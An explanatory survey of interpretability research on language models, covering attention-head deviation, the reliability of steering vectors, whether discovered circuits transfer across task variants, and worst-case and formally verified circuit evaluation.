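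Suppose a head at the token "was" usually gives 0.3 of its attention to "October", 0.1 to "the" and 0.1 to "was" itself. In a text with only these three tokens, the predicted shares are rescaled to sum to 1, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The deviation is $1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})$, where $z$ is the head's real output and $\hat{z}$ is its predicted output. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

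A head can deviate from the prediction because it attends to unusual places or because the tokens it attends to carry unusual information. The prediction ignores word order, so it can't capture effects of a word's position. When Adler and colleagues repeated a 128-token passage, GPT-2's average deviation rose sharply at the start of the second copy, where the model can begin to predict by looking back at the first copy. A known induction head showed the largest rise.

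They also replaced every head in three Pythia models with its prediction for the 1,000 most common tokens, at 19 stages of training. Up to about step 100, this barely worsened the models' predictions. The effect then grew steeply as induction heads formed. Early in training, models therefore seem to use attention for hardly any context-specific computation, even though their predictions are already improving quickly.

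### Which heads deviate most and least

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by averaging each head's output for every token over many contexts, then comparing its actual output with that average. Five of the top seven are in layers 1 and 2 and move information about a token's absolute position. The top 20 also include three induction heads, five of the name movers and backup name movers from the IOI circuit, and four heads that move content such as the topic of a document. Adler and colleagues describe those four only tentatively, and they could not confidently describe another three.

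The heads that deviated least included four duplicate-token heads and four previous-token heads. Each kind applies one rule at every position, whatever the text is about. In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads near the bottom of the ranking mark the repeated name, and name movers near the top use the result. Adler and colleagues propose that looking something up in a text generally requires an early component that labels every token in the same way, because it has no information about which one will matter, and a later component that retrieves whatever the context requires.

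Heads rank high when their average output differs systematically from what the tokens alone would predict, so a head that depends on context can still rank low. For example, a previous-token head attends to the preceding word, so the method predicts its output badly in any single text. These errors cancel when the output is averaged over many texts, so the head ranks low.

Deviation doesn't measure success either. An induction head that copies the wrong token may deviate as much as one that copies the right one. GPT-2's deviation on strings of random tokens was 0.29, the same as on natural text, even though the random strings contained nothing useful to look up. This happened because the averages come from ordinary writing and fit random strings poorly. Deviation always depends on the texts used to compute the averages, although Adler and colleagues found little difference between the collections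 they compared.

They also tested whether a head's deviation can carry a task to another prompt. They averaged each of ten heads' deviations over prompts with worked examples, such as "hot: cold", then added the sum of the ten averages, called a function vector, to a prompt with no examples. With this vector, Gemma 2 2B gave the right answer for 93% of past tenses and 76% of opposites, but only 1% of capital cities. In GPT-2, the vector for capitals made the model name a capital in all 120 tests, but almost never the correct one.

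### Steering vectors as a test of a direction

A function vector is one example of a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. The usual recipe starts with questions that have two possible answers, one that shows the desired trait and one that doesn't. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer. Researchers run the model with each answer attached, record the residual stream at the answer, and average the difference over $N$ questions:

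$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

They then add $\lambda v$ to the stream on new questions, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because the same vector is added for every input, steering tests whether a direction has the same effect on all of them.

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect on each input. It tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as willingness to accept correction. For each input, it measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed as the vector's multiplier $\lambda$ rose from −1.5 to 1.5. On many of the sets that were hard to steer, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, which means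 that the vector moved the answer the wrong way.

A steering vector with no consistent effect would also move about half of the inputs the wrong way, so a figure near 50% doesn't by itself show that steering reverses the trait. In some sets, though, the inputs formed two separate clusters, one of which responded in the wrong direction, and noise alone would not produce that pattern.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had made "A" and "B" each stand for the desired answer half of the time, but the vectors still worked better for one label than for the other, and which label worked better differed from trait to trait. The same was true of "Yes" and "No". These two biases explained much of the variation on some sets but left most of it unexplained on others.

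Steering vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually also worked with new system prompts or user instructions, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

### What predicts reliable steering

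In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used 36 of these question sets to study why some traits are easier to steer than others in Llama-2-7B. The vectors moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. If reliability means how often a vector moves the answer in the intended direction, it ranged from 50% to 97%, depending on the trait.

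Two measurements on the training questions predicted which sets would steer well. The first is how closely the individual differences $a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)$ align with their average, the steering vector. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel and the average is short. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same data, reports that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set had the same length, a typical difference would be more than 75° from the vector in the least steerable sets and about 60° from it in the most steerable, so even the best vectors are rough summaries of the differences.

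The second measurement is how well the two classes of answer separate along the vector. Braun projected the activity for each answer onto the line between the two class averages and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^{+} - \text{mean}^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^{+} + \text{var}^{-})}}$$

If the averages are at 1 and −1 and each class has a standard deviation of 0.25, $d'$ is 8 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 1, and even the best dividing point would put 31% of the answers on the wrong side if both classes are normally distributed. An answer's position on the line is then a poor guide to whether it shows the trait, so moving the answer along the line is less likely to have the intended effect.

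Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction represents the trait well. The correlations support this, but they come from one model, and Braun acknowledges that they don't establish a cause. Other directions separated the classes with little or no overlap even in the least steerable sets, but this is weak evidence that the model represents those traits clearly in another direction. Braun fitted these directions to the same 1,000 activations used to measure the separation, and Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 1,000 points.

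Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but with each format, 29% to 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way. Mohapatra and Bassett made their internal edit in almost the same way, and it switched the answer every time. They changed several positions instead of one, and their paired prompts differed in only one digit, which probably made the individual differences much more consistent.

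Researchers have since found other predictors of how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 pairs of concepts in five models and found that steering tended to work better when the concept's direction was already more closely aligned with the model's output (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). For sparse-autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature's steerability can be predicted partly from how closely other features' directions crowd around its own. How often the features are active together adds little to the prediction.

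All of these measurements rank traits, concepts or features, but they don't identify which inputs will move the wrong way. Braun found that mostly the same question sets were easy to steer across formats, but the individual questions that were easy to steer often differed, and some pairs of formats were negatively correlated. Tan and colleagues found that adding the vector at one layer worked best for most question sets, but *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer differs between inputs and proposes choosing it separately for each one. Braun's two predictors haven't been tested on open-ended writing, where there is no pair of answers to compare.

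What a vector changes when it works is also hard to predict. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four alternatives stayed between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, but three vectors that should not have worked scored 0.61 to 0.67. The study also changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels. If the vector had changed the model's underlying judgement, the effect of steering should have reversed with the labels, but it did not.

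## Testing whether a circuit holds on other inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit by studying one kind of prompt. A component's effect can change with the instruction or the wording, so the circuit may not describe how the model does the same task on other prompts. Researchers can check this with a transfer test, in which they find a circuit on one variant of a task, run it on prompts from a second variant, and compare it with a circuit found on the second.

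### Finding circuits quickly

In most of these studies, a circuit is a set of edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge, which takes too long in larger models.

Many researchers therefore use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. It pairs each prompt with an altered one that calls for a different answer. For a number $a$ that passes along an edge, the score is

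$$\text{score}(a) = \big(a(x_1) - a(x_0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

Here $M$ is an output measure such as the logit difference, $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ is the altered one, and the $x^k$ are evenly spaced steps from $x_0$ to $x_1$. The derivative is the rate at which $M$ changes with $a$ at each step. Suppose $a$ is 2 higher on the original prompt than on the altered one, and the derivatives at four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Their average is 0.3, so the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. An edge carries many of these numbers, and the method adds up their scores. It then averages each edge's total over all the examples and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

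The resulting circuit depends partly on which examples the researcher uses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that the formula gives every step equal weight, even if most of the change in $a$ happens in one of them. When they weighted each step by how much $a$ changed in it, circuits from different samples of the same prompts generally overlapped at least as much as with equal weights, and often more.

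### One transfer test, step by step

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG to run transfer tests on 136 pairs of task variants. In one pair, from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the first variant uses ordinary names and the second calls the people "Person X" and "Person Y", so the answer is a letter. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges, and set aside another 200 prompts for testing.

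On the letter prompts, the letter circuit had a faithfulness of 0.83 and the name circuit 0.56. The shortfall of the name circuit $C_i$ on the letter prompts $D_j$ is therefore

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = F(C_j, D_j) - F(C_i, D_j) = 0.83 - 0.56 = 0.27$$

A small shortfall could be due to chance, because 200 prompts is a limited sample. To allow for this, the researchers drew two random samples with replacement from one variant's test prompts and measured how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set that variant's noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than both variants' noise floors. Here the shortfall exceeded the larger floor, which was 0.04, so the transfer failed. It also failed in the other direction, because the letter circuit scored 0.60 on the name prompts, compared with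 0.73 for the name circuit.

The noise floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. The second source of variation is considerable, since circuits found from separate halves of the same variant had an edge overlap of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical circuits.

### What happened in the 136 pairs

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, naming the object in a given box (entity binding), addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. Paired variants differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the order of the names or the position of the queried item. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

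| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and each of its circuits appears in several of them, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

Some of the one-way failures were large. In lists of eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit had no shortfall on questions about the first, where it scored 1.22. The paper's text describes the first box's circuit as falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give that circuit 0.80 on its own questions.

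Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. One of the circuits may also be poor. The circuit found in Qwen on lists of three boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on those lists, while the circuits found on the six other list lengths all scored at least 0.82 on them. The three-box circuit also failed to transfer to any other length, so all six of its pairs count as one-way. The simplest explanation is that the search for the three-box circuit missed edges the model needs.

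The test also doesn't penalize scores that are too high. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on lists of two, almost double the full model's effect. This counts as a successful transfer, even though the circuit doesn't reproduce what the model does.

Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms than failure in one. If one circuit were generally poor, the other should easily match it on the poor circuit's own variant. Four of the seven two-way failures were in IOI. Three of these compared names with letters, one in each model, and the fourth compared three people with an added sentence in Llama. The other three failures compared the eighth box with the third and with the fourth in Qwen, and with the first in Llama. Some failures were narrow; on questions about the fourth box, Qwen's circuit for the eighth box fell short by 5.9 percentage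 points, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

The Qwen failures fit the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models rely on position at the ends of a list and on other signals in the middle, but the Llama failure doesn't, because the first and eighth boxes are at the ends.

The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

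### One circuit for two tasks

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks in the data used to find a circuit. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, worse than the ablated baseline, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as addition's own circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the 0.60 scored by that task's own circuit.

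The mixed circuit was the same size as the others, since all kept 5% of the edges. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Averaging the scores over all the examples had put edges from both mechanisms near the top of the ranking.

The same thing happened in all ten combinations of task and model tested with EAP-IG. With plain EAP, a cruder version that uses the gradient at a single point, it happened in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit worked for addition but scored only 0.08 on entity binding.

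When a model handles a single task in several ways, they can look like one mechanism, just as a mixture of two tasks can. To address this, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the examples before averaging their scores. They calculate every edge's score on each example separately and mark the edges that together account for 99% of the total. They then compress each example's marks to 20 numbers, group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm, and find a circuit for each group.

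This grouping worked well when the differences were large. In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, all of the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant. The groups' circuits were less clearly separated. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed this more weakly. Random groups also showed a separation in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of variants in these tests, which a researcher with unlabelled data couldn't do. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test rather than as established mechanisms.

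### Different edges, same function

Circuits can also differ greatly while doing the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to very common in the model's training data. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. All five conditions use the same rule and differ only in their words.

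The researchers extracted 75 circuits, three for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used ACDC, which tries removing edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if the model's output stays close enough to the original. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts.

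The researchers then examined the edges that appeared in only one condition. If the edges found only for rare words were specific to rare words, for example, they should help mainly with rare words. The researchers added each condition's edges to a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

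The strict core alone reached only 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Each search seems to find only some of several usable routes, so keeping only the edges that every search finds removes some that the computation needs.

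An interchange intervention on the full model, without any circuit, gave the same result. Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt with a different target. In the four larger models, the output switched to the new target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The one effect of word frequency on processing was that the models settled on their answer in later layers when the words were rare. The researchers could not explain this delay, which appeared in both the full models and the circuits.

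Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Rai and colleagues' test might well classify such a pair as one-way. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, though transfer between bands remained high.

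### Lenient scoring and a positive control

A circuit's score can depend heavily on how strictly researchers isolate it. Under strict scoring, they keep only the selected edges. Under the lenient scoring that Makou and colleagues say most studies use, they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. In Pythia-1.4B, lenient scoring raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97%. It made an incomplete circuit look almost perfect by restoring most of what was missing. The increase was smaller in the other models, with the smallest being 22 points in Pythia-70M.

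A study that finds no functional difference must also show that it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not use of the table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. These ablations, done before any search for circuits, established that the six models used separate mechanisms for the two rules.

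The researchers then applied their usual procedure to those six models. Repeat circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect mechanisms this distinct. The researchers say that their control does not settle whether it would also detect mechanisms that share many components in an ordinary language model.

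### Consistency and specificity

Transfer tests compare whole datasets, but the examples within a dataset may also differ. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. To measure how consistent a task's circuits were, they collected the units that appeared in at least half of them and calculated the share of each circuit that these units covered. When they found the circuits with EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% for individual neurons.

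A circuit is specific to a task if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. The difference in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits made of whole components, but 29.4 points for circuits made of neurons. However, removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not affect accuracy on that task.

Circuits of whole components look consistent largely because the same MLP blocks appear in nearly all of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Such a circuit could pass a transfer test simply because it contains parts that the model needs for almost any task.

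Circuits of edges are more specific than that, as the failures to transfer between addition and entity binding show, but not entirely specific. In tests by Rai and colleagues, Llama's IOI circuit still had a faithfulness of 0.50 on repeated sequences. A circuit's transfer score within a task is therefore easier to interpret alongside its score on an unrelated task.

Low consistency among neurons doesn't show that every example has its own mechanism. Scores from a single example are noisy, and several neurons may be able to do the same job. Some neurons may also matter only for certain inputs. For example, an arithmetic neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 should matter only for some sums.

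Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP, another attribution method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 0.23 at the level of whole components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Prompt templates and families of prompts

Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits differ between prompt templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with different words. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples of subject-verb agreement. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

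They conclude that nobody may be able to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of ways. Their main evidence doesn't establish this, because it compares edges and scores without testing one template's circuit on another template. The overlap between their two groups was far lower than the 0.37 that Makou and colleagues found between interchangeable circuits, so a real difference is more plausible here, but only such a test could confirm it. They do describe one relevant failure, in which patching a circuit from one example to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another.

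Training a model to use few nonzero weights increased the overlap between circuits for different templates, but it also increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The added overlap may therefore come from components being used for several tasks, rather than from the model using one method for all templates.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes the differences between prompts in more detail. Its method, ACC++, traces a circuit using a single run of the model and no altered prompt. It starts with an attention head that attends to a particular token and splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction. It then removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, and treats the removed contributions as the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for the heads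 that produced those signals gives a graph of the whole computation.

For IOI, these graphs formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller differences in wording. Many of the same heads appeared in each cluster but received different signals. In a version of the task in four languages, models also reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

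Rai and colleagues included the same change in name order in their transfer tests. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that name the subject first had a faithfulness of 0.55 on prompts with the other order, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found on those prompts. The reverse transfer failed, because the second circuit scored only 0.52 on subject-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the first. Ablating edges directly instead of estimating their effects gave the same one-way pattern. One set of edges can therefore support both orders fairly well, even though the signals passing along them differ. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether a mechanism is defined by its connections or by the information they carry.

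### When the isolated circuit outperforms the model

A circuit can succeed on new inputs for reasons that have little to do with how the full model works. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) tested the original IOI circuit on prompts in which both names repeat. If the circuit works by avoiding the repeated name, it should fail on these prompts. But the isolated circuit favored the correct name, and more strongly than the full model did.

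This happens because Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by position as well as by component. It includes the duplicate-detecting heads only at the second mention of the subject, called S2. When researchers run the circuit alone, they replace those heads' output at every other position with average activity. If "Mary" also repeats, the isolated circuit still receives the signal to avoid "John" but not the matching signal about "Mary", while the full model receives both. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking.

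A separate search for circuits on the new prompts found ones that reused all the original heads and added some input edges, so the model seems to extend the same mechanism to harder prompts. But the isolated circuit's high score came partly from the ablation, and would have been a misleading measure of how the model handles such prompts.

EAP-IG and ACDC usually keep or remove an edge at every position at once. This avoids this problem, but if two contexts use the same edge at different positions, a circuit found on either context will include the edge at both positions. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this could make transfer in their study look stronger than if they had selected edges separately at each position.

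### Why the studies disagree, and what would settle a case

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers varied. Makou and colleagues changed the words in a copying task but not the structure of the prompts, and found one mechanism. Rai and colleagues changed the structure, and most of their failures were in entity binding and IOI, where position and format can affect how a model finds the answer. The two studies agree where they overlap most, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred both ways on repeated sequences, which closely resemble the copying task.

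Whether a circuit seems to hold on other inputs also depends on the level of detail at which it is described. Circuits of whole components look alike even for unrelated tasks, while circuits of neurons differ from one example to the next. The same attention heads can also receive different signals on different inputs.

Results also depend on the extraction method and the metric. ACDC and EAP-IG selected quite different edges on the copying task, with overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered at least 79% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered at most 15%. Yet EAP-IG circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on their own variants in tests by Rai and colleagues, who measured the logit difference between right and wrong answers. That is an easier standard than requiring the right word to have the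 highest logit.

Before claiming that a model uses different mechanisms in two contexts, researchers should show that each circuit works well in its own context under strict scoring. The two circuits should differ from each other more than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same context do. Each circuit should also fail in the other context, by more than the variation between repeats. These results should hold with another extraction method and another kind of ablation. An intervention on the full model should also damage performance in one context while leaving the other mostly intact, as the ablations did in the small transformers with two rules. Even then, the claim covers only typical inputs, because averages can hide individual prompts on which a circuit behaves very differently from the model.

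The difference between names and letters in IOI comes closest to meeting this standard. Transfer failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it also failed when Rai and colleagues ablated edges directly. The name circuit scored 0.62 on letter prompts against 0.90, and the letter circuit scored 0.65 on name prompts against 0.94. The mechanisms plausibly differ, because the letter prompts end with the word "Person", which has already appeared before each possible answer, so the model may be able to continue a repeated pattern. But Rai and colleagues did not measure how much transfer varies between repeat circuits from the same variant, or test whether disabling one circuit in the full model leaves performance on the other variant intact.

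## Worst-case tests and formal guarantees for circuits

A circuit with a high average score can still fail to match the model on a particular kind of prompt, such as those the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several IOI circuits for GPT-2 small, including the original one, by counting how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. With everything outside the circuit set to its average activity, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors, despite a faithfulness of 0.956.

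The errors were too rare to affect the average much. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would have agreed with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors. The original circuit also lacked components that contribute to the errors. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and position raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

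Researchers can look for such failures by searching for the inputs on which a circuit and its model differ most. They can also try to rule them out by proving a limit on how much the two can differ.

### Searching for the worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, proposed judging circuits by their worst cases. They measured the difference between the model's predictions and the circuit's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

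$$D = \sum_w M(w)\,\ln\frac{M(w)}{C(w)}$$

where $M(w)$ and $C(w)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next word $w$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is certain of one word, the divergence is $-\ln C(w)$ for that word, so it is 0.69 when the circuit gives the word a probability of 50% and 4.6 when the circuit gives it 1%.

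They tested the IOI circuit and two other published circuits. One is GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The other, from a small four-layer transformer, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's description (docstring).

For each circuit, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the activity of everything outside the circuit. They paired every ordinary prompt with every corrupted one, for a million pairs, and examined those with the largest divergence. They also ran a version where each corrupted prompt matched the ordinary one more closely. For IOI, both prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names.

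| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI cases often involved romantic objects. Of the ten worst pairs, four were about giving a kiss, two were about giving a necklace, and four were about a basketball, including the single worst. When the researchers grouped all the prompts by object, the circuit again did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace". They suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic, though they did not identify any such components.

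The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt containing an early year such as 1601, which leaves many.

### How the corrupted prompt affects the verdict

The IOI circuit looks much worse when the test allows any corrupted prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit depends only on the names, so changing the place or the object should make no difference.

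The objection is that the divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while the circuit was meant to explain why the model prefers one name to the other. In the worst pair, the model's first choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them", which is also grammatical. Five of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, so the prompt being tested was only partly responsible for their high divergence. A high divergence shows that the circuit leaves out something that affects the next word, but what it leaves out may have little to do with choosing between names.

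Some of the extreme values are also hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In one pair with a divergence of 13.35, the circuit and the model both rank "Erica" first, and the logits shown would normally give a much smaller divergence. The examples for matched pairs don't seem to have this problem, so they are probably more reliable.

With matched pairs, the IOI circuit is usually close to the model, but its worst failures are on the task itself. In a prompt where Jacob gave Stephen a necklace, the model correctly continued with "Stephen" while the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob". The largest divergence was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. Even under this more lenient test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found real failures that the average hid.

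### How many samples a bound requires

The largest divergence in a sample may be smaller than the largest that exists, because the sample may miss a worse input. A percentile is easier to bound. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many samples are enough to set an upper limit on the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of pairs do not exceed.

To bound the percentile $p$ with a safety margin $\epsilon$, a researcher draws $n$ independent samples, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position $k = \lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

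$$P = F_{\text{Binom}}(k - 1;\ n,\ p)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability that at most $k-1$ of the $n$ samples fall in the lowest share $p$ of the distribution.

Bounding the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01 takes 1,282 samples. The researcher uses the 1,231st smallest value as the upper bound. This value is too low only if at least 1,231 samples come from the lowest 95% of the distribution. About 1,218 are expected to, and the chance of 1,231 or more is about 5%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples.

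The calculation works for a model of any size and a distribution of any shape. But it requires independent samples, and the million pairs in the main experiment reused the same 2,000 prompts. If the pairs count as only 1,000 independent samples, the confidence for the 95th percentile with the same margin falls to about 92%.

The bound covers only the sampled distribution. The IOI prompts mentioned eight possible objects, so drawing more samples cannot show how the circuit handles a ninth. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask, for example, what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give away an atomic bomb. Even for the eight objects, a bound on the 95th percentile does not limit how badly the circuit does in the remaining 5% of cases.

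### Proving that a circuit matches its model

A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody has sampled. This matters because a circuit can agree with the model on one input while computing a very different function on other inputs, as Wu and colleagues point out.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits with such proofs in small networks that process images. They call a circuit input-robust if

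$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here $f_G$ is the output of the full network and $f_C$ is the output of the circuit, with all other components held at constant values. The region $Z$ contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

To check this condition, they joined a copy of the circuit and the full network into one larger network that gave both the same input. They then used an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, to determine whether any image in the region could make the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. Such a verifier calculates limits on the outputs over the whole region. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

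To find a circuit, the researchers started with the full network and tried to remove one component at a time, beginning with the last layers. They left a component out only if the verifier could prove that the smaller circuit still met the condition. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the condition only on the chosen images, usually three per circuit. They then used the verifier to test how many of these sampling-based circuits were robust over the whole region.

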